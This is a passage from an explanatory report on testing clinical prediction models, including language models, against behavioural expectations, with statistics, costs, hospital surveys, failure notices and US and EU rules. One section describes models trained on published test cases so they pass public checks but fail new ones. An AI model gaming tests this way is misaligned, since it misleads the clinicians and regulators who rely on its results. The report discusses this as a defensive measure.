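The second source of work is making valid altered records. A tester can check output bounds, required answers and agreement between outputs on unaltered records. The other types of expectation need edited copies, or a series of records for a rule that applies over time. Editing a clinical note takes more work than editing a table of inputs. A filter for impossible values is easy to write but removes few invalid records. In the heart disease pilot by Wu and colleagues, it removed none of the altered records made from correct data.

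The access and computation needed for a check depend more on the model than on the expectation. Anyone who can submit records to a model can test it, but proving that it meets an expectation or constraining it to be monotonic requires access to the model itself.

Interpreting a violation can take more work than the rest of the check combined. If a model predicts a higher risk of death within 30 days than within 90, it is wrong regardless of the data. But if predicted risk falls as tumour stage rises, the cause could be a software fault, the treatment paradox, another input linked to stage or a mistaken expectation. Finding the cause requires someone who knows both the disease and the data.

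The table gives rough judgements of how practical each check is, based on these factors. It assumes that a hospital can run a model on records of its choice but cannot see inside it, unless the model is a printed score that anyone can read.

| Expectation | Rule set or score | Learned risk model | Treatment adviser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Easy: read the points table | Moderate: quick to run, but treatment can explain a failure | Hard: sicker patients do not always need more treatment | Hard: every mention of the value has to change |
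| Invariance | Easy: see whether the input is in the table | Moderate: one value to change, but people disagree about sex and race | Moderate: a trivial change can tip a close choice | Moderate: rewording is cheap, but someone has to check the meaning |
| Output bound | Easy: add up the highest points | Moderate: few risks have an agreed limit | Easy: drug references list maximum doses | Moderate: software has to find the dose in the reply |
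| Required answer | Easy: enter the cases by hand | Easy: one run for each clear-cut case | Moderate: doctors agree on few treatments for every patient | Moderate: someone has to judge the replies |
| Limit on jumps | Easy to see, but the designers chose the jumps | Moderate: nobody has agreed on the limit | Hard: switching drugs is always a jump | Hard: two pieces of advice have no obvious distance between them |
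| Agreement between outputs | Easy: compare the two tables | Easy: logic settles it | Moderate: needs a list of treatments that conflict | Moderate: both questions need repeat runs |
| Rule over time | Seldom applies: each result stands alone | Seldom applies: a prediction does not treat the patient | Hard: needs a model of the patient's body | Hard: needs a simulated patient and repeat runs |

A hospital with little time could start with the easy checks, but they would not have found the reversal in the bladder cancer model. For a learned risk model, a few monotonicity tests are worth adding on inputs whose direction of effect appears in a published risk table.

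### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a tester checks n patients and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients. With 300 patients and no violations, the upper limit is 1%. With the 61 patients in the heart disease pilot's test set, it is nearly 5%. Some statisticians use a stricter convention. A University of York guide sets the chance at 2.5% instead of 5%, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n, or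 1.2% for 300 patients. Testers should therefore report which version they used.

The rule requires independent cases. If a tester raises lactate in ten steps for each of 30 patients, the 300 tests come from only 30 patients, so the limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

The limit also applies to only one expectation at a time. Suppose a model passes 12 expectations, each with no violations in 300 patients. Each 1% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 60%. To be 95% confident in all 12 limits at once, the tester can divide the 5% by 12. Each limit then becomes about 5.5/n, where n is the number of patients, and keeping it at 1% takes about 550 patients.

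Even a low limit on the overall violation rate doesn't rule out frequent violations among patients with rare conditions. Suppose one patient in 200 has a rare condition and the model violates the expectation for all of them. The overall violation rate is 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit and consistent with finding no violations in 300 patients. A random sample of 300 would include only one or two such patients on average, and 22% of samples would include none.

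To show that the violation rate within the group is below 1%, the tester needs 300 patients who have the condition. Finding them by random sampling would take about 60,000 patients. It takes much less work to search the records for the condition, test those patients and report their violation rate separately. A small hospital may not have 300 such patients, in which case it can only report a higher limit, such as 7.5% for 40 patients.

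### Counting model calls

Checking a model against 12 expectations on 10,000 patients, with two versions of each record per expectation, takes 240,000 model calls. A typical risk model would finish in four minutes at a thousandth of a second per call. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the tester might run each version ten times, which makes 2.4 million calls. At two seconds per reply, these would take about 56 days one at a time, or about 13 hours with 100 running at once. At one cent per call, they would cost $24,000.

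Some savings do not weaken the result:

- **Score each original once.** The same original can serve all 12 comparisons, which cuts the total from 240,000 to 130,000, or from 2.4 million to 1.3 million with repeats. The original and altered runs must use the same version of the model. With a language model, an unlucky set of runs on an original will affect all 12 comparisons for that patient.
- **Test fewer patients, chosen at random.** If a model's advice changes for 4% of patients, a sample of 1,000 estimates this to within about 1.2 percentage points and a sample of 10,000 to within 0.4. The larger sample is seldom worth ten times the money.
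- **Use the model's probabilities.** Where the software shows them, they can replace the ten repeats.
- **Screen first.** The tester can run every pair three times, then run only the pairs that seem to differ another 20 times. The verdict should rest on the 20 new runs, because pairs chosen for looking different will include some that did so by chance. Screening is good for finding counterexamples but misses small effects, so it can underestimate the violation rate.

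Other savings change what the test measures. Short templates are cheaper to run than full notes, but language models reacted to vital signs much more reliably in templates. A smaller model from the same company is also cheaper, but its results may not apply to the model clinicians use. A tester who keeps adding patients until the violation rate looks acceptable will report a rate that is too low.

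### Who can run which check?

A developer with the weights and the training data can run every check in the table. The developer can also retrain the model with constraints and compare the two versions, or attempt a proof if the model is small enough for a solver.

Most hospitals have less access. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. It found that 69% used predictive models, 77% used generative AI such as language models, and 54% used AI for clinical decision support. The table shows who developed the models, and hospitals could name more than one source.

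| Source | Hospitals using predictive models | Hospitals using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplies their electronic records | 74% | 61% |
| Another company | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

The researchers think most "self-developed" AI is a commercial product that the hospital has adapted, for example by writing prompts for it. A hospital may therefore not have access to the weights of a model it calls its own.

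Even a small hospital that can only query a model can test it on altered records. If 5% of patients die, 300 records include about 15 deaths, which is too few for a precise AUROC but enough records for a useful monotonicity test. The hospital still needs someone to run the test, and *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that several studies found a shortage of dedicated staff and technical infrastructure in rural settings.

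The hospital also needs a way to submit an edited record. Many products read their inputs directly from the live record system, where staff should not enter made-up lactate results. Medication ordering offers a precedent. Leapfrog Group's *Prepare for CPOE Tool* describes a timed test, first used in 2008, in which hospitals enter made-up patients and drug orders into their own ordering system and record any warnings. According to Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025), the test covers common, serious medication errors known to harm patients. The test is essentially a list of required answers, and a hospital can run it without seeing the vendor's code. The same approach could work for a risk model if the made-up patients came in pairs that differed in one input.

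A regulator who has only documents can't run these checks but can judge whether a developer's evidence makes sense. The documents should state the specification, the plausible domain, the tolerance, the model version and the number of cases left after filtering. A regulator who suspects a problem can ask for counterexamples, or for query access to rerun a sample of the checks.

Such documents may become less common in the United States. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in December 2025 the government proposed that its certification rules for decision support software no longer require a model card, a summary of how a developer built and tested a model.

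### What do hospitals test?

Hospitals say they test a lot, but the surveys don't ask about behavioural expectations. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give these figures for US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024:

| Evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
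| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

In each row, at least 95% of the responding hospitals either evaluated at least a few models or didn't know whether they had, so at most 5% reported evaluating none. One person answered for each hospital, only 51% of hospitals replied, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full study to a quick look at a vendor's dashboard.

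The American Hospital Association (2026) survey questionnaire uses the same three categories. Its example of a bias check for predictive models is comparing how often false alarms occur in different groups of patients. This is not an invariance test, because it compares different patients. Another question is whether hospitals have information on how developers built and tested their tools. A hospital that tested a model on altered records would have no obvious place to report it, so these surveys cannot show how many hospitals run such tests.

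UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a smaller survey in which 92% of health systems evaluated outside AI tools before using them, but only 44% had an environment for testing them. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* gives the second figure as 11 of 25 executives, so it is imprecise. Some executives said that AI built into a vendor's platform was hard to validate. UPMC helped run the survey and has developed a testing platform, so it has an interest in the finding that others lack one.

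In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. This would be a good time to test the model on altered records, because it is already connected to real data and cannot yet affect care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor AI, notes that no formal guidance exists for such trials. It also found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

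Accreditation may change this. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026. One of its five areas is monitoring and validating safety performance. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, earlier guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they would validate it on a sample that represents local patients. It also suggests comparing outputs with "a set of known parameters", which is close to checking for a required answer or an output bound. The guidance doesn't mention altering records.

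### Testing again after an update

The Joint Commission's guidance recommends that vendors tell hospitals about updates that might call for an unplanned check. A hospital should put this in the contract, because it may have no other way of knowing that a vendor has changed the model.

Retesting takes less work than the first test because the expectations, altered records and software already exist. The hospital can first run the new version on a few hundred stored records and compare its outputs with the old version's. If a vendor describes an update as cosmetic and a risk model's outputs are identical, a short list of required answers is probably enough. If many predictions have changed, the hospital should run the full set of tests. It should also retest when its own systems change. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, an unchanged model can begin to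 violate expectations.

Reusing the same patients makes it easy to compare versions, but it weakens the evidence if the developer has seen their cases. Suppose a tester finds four violations in 300 cases, the developer adjusts the model until all four disappear, and the tester runs the same 300 again. A result of zero violations would no longer show that the true rate is below 1%, because the developer fitted the model to those cases. The tester would need 300 new cases to show that.

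Once a test suite is published, a developer can train a model on its cases, either deliberately or because a language model's training data happened to include them. The risk is greatest for tests of required answers and reworded notes, because a model can memorise a finite list. It is smaller for monotonicity tests, because a constraint that removes every violation from the published cases also removes them for all other patients. The suite should still require a minimum response to dangerous values, to catch models that ignore the input.

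A good compromise is to publish the specifications and keep the test records private. Developers then know what clinicians expect, and each hospital can draw a new sample from its own patients. Leapfrog similarly gives hospitals a sample test to try before a separate one that counts towards their score. Comparing results on public and private cases can also expose a model trained to pass the public ones. If a model breaks an expectation in none of 300 published cases but in 18 of 300 new ones, the published result is unreliable, and 6% is the better estimate of how often the model fails.

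## How should a failure be reported to clinicians?

A doctor who is about to act on a prediction can't use a violation rate that stays in the developer's files. Hospitals need to hear about failures before they buy a model, while staff are using it, and when it scores a type of patient it handles badly. Each of these reports has different readers, who can take different actions.

| Report | Who reads it | What they can do about a failure |
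|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | The committee that chooses software, with a clinician from the specialty | Refuse the model, ask for a corrected version, or limit its use in the contract |
| Standing label | Everyone who uses the model | Give its output less weight for some patients or decisions |
| Warning or withheld output | The clinician treating one patient | Ignore one prediction and use another method |

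The committee has weeks to decide, so the report it receives can be long. The report should list every expectation the developer tested, including those the model met, and give the plausible domain, tolerance and number of cases for each. It should also name the obvious expectations that nobody tested. Otherwise a developer who tested two expectations and found no failures will look better than one who tested 20 and found three.

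Clinicians can't retrain the model and may look at its label only once, so one or two sentences per failure are enough, with a link to the full report. A clinician who sees a warning during a ward round has a few seconds to read it, so the warning has to include what to do about this patient.

### What the report should contain

For the made-up lactate test described earlier, clinicians should be told that the predicted risk of death wrongly fell in 19 of 190 patients when the tester raised their lactate values by 1 mmol/L.

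The report should open with the expectation in plain words, such as "If two patients differ only in lactate, the one with the higher lactate should not have the lower predicted risk of death." Some readers will disagree with an expectation, and they need to know what it is before they read about the failures.

The report should next give a counterexample, showing two patients' values with units and the model's prediction for each. Most clinicians can judge such a pair faster than they can interpret a violation rate. The report should include a typical pair as well as the worst one, because readers who see only the worst will think the problem is bigger than it is.

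The report should give both the rate and the size of the violations. "19 of 190 patients, with a median fall of three points and a largest fall of 12" is more useful than "10%". If the hospital acts at a particular risk threshold, the report should also count the patients whose prediction crossed it.

The report should also name the patients affected. Here, 15 of the 19 violations were among the 30 patients with liver disease.

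The likely cause affects what users should do. If a laboratory has changed its units, every prediction is suspect and the hospital should switch the model off until someone fixes the fault. If the treatment paradox is responsible, the hospital may only need to stop using the model for treatment decisions. Developers often can't prove the cause, so the report should make clear when it is only suspected.

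The report should end with a specific action for the doctor, such as "In patients with liver disease, ignore this estimate and use the unit's usual severity score." "Interpret with caution" is too vague to act on. The report also needs a date and the model's version, since a retrained model may have different faults.

### A draft notice for the bladder cancer model

The published results on the bladder cancer model provide most of the details needed for such a notice. This example notice is for the version without monotonic constraints.

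| Part | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Expectation | If two patients differ only in that one has a higher tumour stage, or has carcinoma in situ, that patient should not have the lower predicted risk of recurrence. |
| How often the model fails | Raising the stage by one level lowered the predicted risk in 74 of every 100 tests. Adding carcinoma in situ lowered it in 90 of every 100. |
| Size | The largest falls were 22 percentage points for stage and 20 for carcinoma in situ. |
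| Example | Patients A and B are identical, except that B's tumour is one stage higher. The model gives B a risk 22 points lower than A's. *(Developer to add both records and both risks.)* |
| Patients affected | Anyone with stage T1 or Tis disease, or with carcinoma in situ. |
| Likely cause | Patients with more advanced disease may have received stronger treatment in the trial. Nobody has confirmed this. |
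| What to do | Do not use a low predicted risk to delay a check-up or withhold treatment in these patients. Use the guideline risk group instead. |
| Model and data | XGBoost without constraints, trained on 435 UK trial patients who enrolled between 2007 and 2012. |

The example is incomplete because Abbas and colleagues report the largest fall in risk for each input but not the two risks being compared. They also didn't write the advice, so urologists would have to approve it. The advice focuses on check-ups because a falsely low risk could do harm there. For high-risk disease, European guidelines call for a bladder examination every three months for the first two years.

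"74 of every 100 tests" means that the prediction usually moved the wrong way when the stage changed, and some of those movements may have been tiny. Readers could easily take it to mean that the prediction is wrong for 74% of patients. It would also help them to know how often a fall would have changed a decision. In another part of the study, Abbas and colleagues divided patients into three groups, with boundaries at predicted risks of 35% and 55%. A fall of 21.8 points could take a patient from the highest group to the lowest, for example from 56% to 34.2%. The developer could count how many patients changed group and put that number in the notice.

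The standing label could shorten the notice to one sentence: "Do not rely on a low risk from this model in a patient with stage T1 or Tis disease or carcinoma in situ."

The constrained version barely uses stage, grade and carcinoma in situ, so it too needs a label, with instructions for urologists to account for these factors separately.

### Would clinicians notice without a report?

Sometimes a fault is obvious from the output. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied such faults with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward that had a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up, and the physician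 could revise the prescription. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Asking for one would probably have prevented the harm, provided a senior colleague was available.

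These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The researchers say their definition of unsafe could exaggerate how often physicians would step in.

The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped also matters, because unsafe advice should be much rarer in practice than in the simulation. The simulation had twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, and physicians stopped about 63 unsafe ones and 44 safe ones. The AI Clinician, the sepsis system discussed earlier, made an unsafe choice at 2.0% of decision points. If physicians reacted to it as they did in the simulation, then in every 1,000 recommendations they would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. They might well come to trust a system that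 was usually right, but then they would probably miss more of the unsafe advice. A report that identifies where a model fails could help with both problems, because clinicians could be more suspicious of its advice for the patients it is likely to get wrong and less suspicious for the rest.

A reversed risk is also much harder to spot than an extreme dose. Abbas and colleagues show the predictions for a 76-year-old patient with a single 1.7 cm tumour at stage Ta and grade 3, the highest grade. The unconstrained model predicted a 27.0% risk of recurrence and the constrained model 28.7%, and neither figure looks wrong. The only visible clue was in the SHAP chart, where the high grade contributed −0.6 points in the unconstrained model and +0.2 in the constrained one.

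### Explanations are a poor substitute for a warning

The screen in the simulation also displayed four kinds of explanation, such as the five inputs that had supposedly influenced the advice most. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. When the advice was unsafe, they looked at the AI screen 37% more often, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations. They also did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. Festor and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on explanations as a protection against unsafe AI.

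They also cite earlier experiments in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models when judging written cases or medical images. In the study by Vallon and colleagues, the clinicians who compared SHAP charts did not favour the constrained model overall.

Colleagues may also have some influence. Each physician received two unsafe recommendations, and for one of them the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. The researchers suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits and limits, and on who is legally responsible, could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

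None of these experiments tested how clinicians respond to a report of a known behavioural failure. The results show that clinicians catch some faults unaided and that explanations add little, which is a reason to try failure reports but not evidence that they work. A fair trial would give the report to a random half of the clinicians and include both faulty and sound predictions. If it included only faulty ones, a report that made clinicians reject more predictions of every kind would appear to work.

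### When to warn and when to withhold

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts that ordering software shows them, often for good reasons. A warning about a model will meet the same fate if it appears too often. In the lactate example, a hospital could choose among three rules:

| When the warning appears | Warnings per 190 patients | Violations covered |
|---|---|---|
| For every patient | 190 | 19 of 19 |
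| For patients with liver disease | 30 | 15 of 19 |
| When this patient's own prediction falls as lactate rises | 19 | 19 of 19 |

The third rule gives the fewest warnings and requires one extra model run per patient to score an altered copy of the record. But it shows only that the two predictions are in the wrong order. The error may be in the prediction for the altered copy, not the one for the real patient. The second rule is cruder but easier to explain, and it works even if the hospital cannot submit altered records.

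Neither approach would make the bladder cancer model usable. Of the 435 patients, 231 (53%) had stage T1 or Tis disease, so a warning for this group would appear for more than half of patients. A hospital would do better to replace the model.

Withholding the prediction is safer than showing it with a warning when the decision is urgent and the clinician has another method to fall back on. The US Food and Drug Administration says in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to consider other information. A clinician in a hurry may read the prediction and miss the warning beside it.

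Withholding a model's output is also risky. The FDA distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. If a sepsis model makes no prediction for a patient and the screen doesn't show this, the nurse may take the lack of an alert to mean that sepsis is unlikely. The screen should therefore show that the model made no prediction, and why.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* describes a more automatic version in which a second model suppresses predictions that are likely to be poor. The study simulated clinicians' decisions, and the researchers say that future work must establish how suppression affects clinicians' trust. They also encountered a form of the treatment paradox, in which a patient whom staff triage as urgent may do well because treatment came quickly, making the triage look mistaken. As a precaution,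 the researchers let predictions raise a patient's urgency but never lower it.

### Do existing labels ask about direction?

Several formats already exist for describing a model to its users. Since January 2025, US certification rules have required vendors of electronic record software to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool in a certified product. These attributes, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, training data, validation, performance, maintenance, and known risks and limits. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

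A developer who knew about a reversal could report it under known risks and limits. But a developer who had never tested for one would have nothing to report, and the label would look the same as that of a model that had passed. If developers were also asked, "For which inputs have you tested the direction of effect, and what did you find?", buyers could see from the label when no inputs had been tested.

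The Model Facts label, which Mark Sendak and colleagues proposed in 2020, fits on one page and includes a section for warnings. The Coalition for Health AI's model card includes similar information in more detail. A developer could describe a reversal in either, but neither has a specific field for whether predicted risk rises or falls with each input.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for research papers about prediction models. Abbas and colleagues describe it as covering accuracy, calibration, explanation, transparent specification of the model and assessment of fairness. By their description, no item specifically covers the direction of each input's effect, although a full specification would let readers see a wrong sign among the weights of a logistic regression.

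### US disclosure duties end on 28 December 2026

The US government has repealed the source attribute requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the rule, known as HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December. It will then remove the duties to support source attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools.

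ONC based its reasoning partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it first proposed the change. Others wanted to keep the requirement. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision support rules unchanged.

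ONC's argument has some force against the standing label, because a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a link to 31 facts, few of which bear on that patient. It is much weaker against the report before purchase, which a few people can read once on behalf of thousands of users. Low readership also doesn't show that clinicians would ignore a single sentence about when to distrust a prediction.

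Hospitals will now have to get this information through their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their vendor agreements, because many of the capabilities the rule removes will depend on contracts and market expectations. A hospital could ask for the results of direction tests on named inputs, permission to run its own tests, and prompt notice of any violation another customer finds. Large hospital groups will find it easier to get these terms than small hospitals.

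### Which tools does the FDA oversee?

The FDA's guidance, which it issued on 29 January 2026, explains when decision support software is not a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
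4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The FDA can treat very similar models differently depending on their intended use. It does not plan to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if the software meets the other criteria. The same software would be a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A model that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care would also be a device. The FDA would probably not actively oversee the bladder cancer model, which uses clinical details to predict a recurrence over several years, but it probably would oversee an intensive care model that used lactate to trigger urgent treatment.

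For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the data, the method and the validation results. Clinicians should be able to see where performance is untested or varies widely between groups of patients. The software should also point out missing or unexpected input values for the current patient. To avoid overload, the FDA wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first. It says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the information. A failure notice would fit these recommendations well. But the recommendations don't mention the direction of effects, and the guidance is not binding.

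The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to tell users about known circumstances in which a system could endanger health. A known reversal of disease severity would seem to qualify. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

### Reports from clinicians back to developers

Clinicians will find some failures that no tester thought of. Abbas and colleagues point out that when clinicians reject a prediction because it contradicts what they know about a disease, others often see this as resistance to change. A clinician who rejected the bladder cancer model's prediction for this reason would have been right.

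Official reporting channels have gaps. In the United States, anyone can report a problem with a medical device to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, but much decision support software is not a device. HTI-5 keeps a requirement that certified software let users give feedback on evidence-based tools, such as reminders drawn from a guideline, but not on predictive models, which are more likely to contain a hidden reversal. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but this may not cover an odd prediction that a doctor notices and ignores, because no serious incident has occurred.

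A hospital needs its own channel for clinicians to report failures, ideally a button beside the prediction. The software should save the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with the output and the model version, because the patient's record may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The clinician only has to add what they expected to see.

The hospital can then turn the complaint into a test. Suppose a urologist reports that the model gave a patient with stage T1 disease a lower risk than a patient with stage Ta. The two patients probably differ in other ways, so a tester should change only the stage in their records and in a few hundred others. If the predicted risk is lower with T1 than with Ta in many of these records, the hospital can add a warning to the label the same day and send the vendor the counterexamples.
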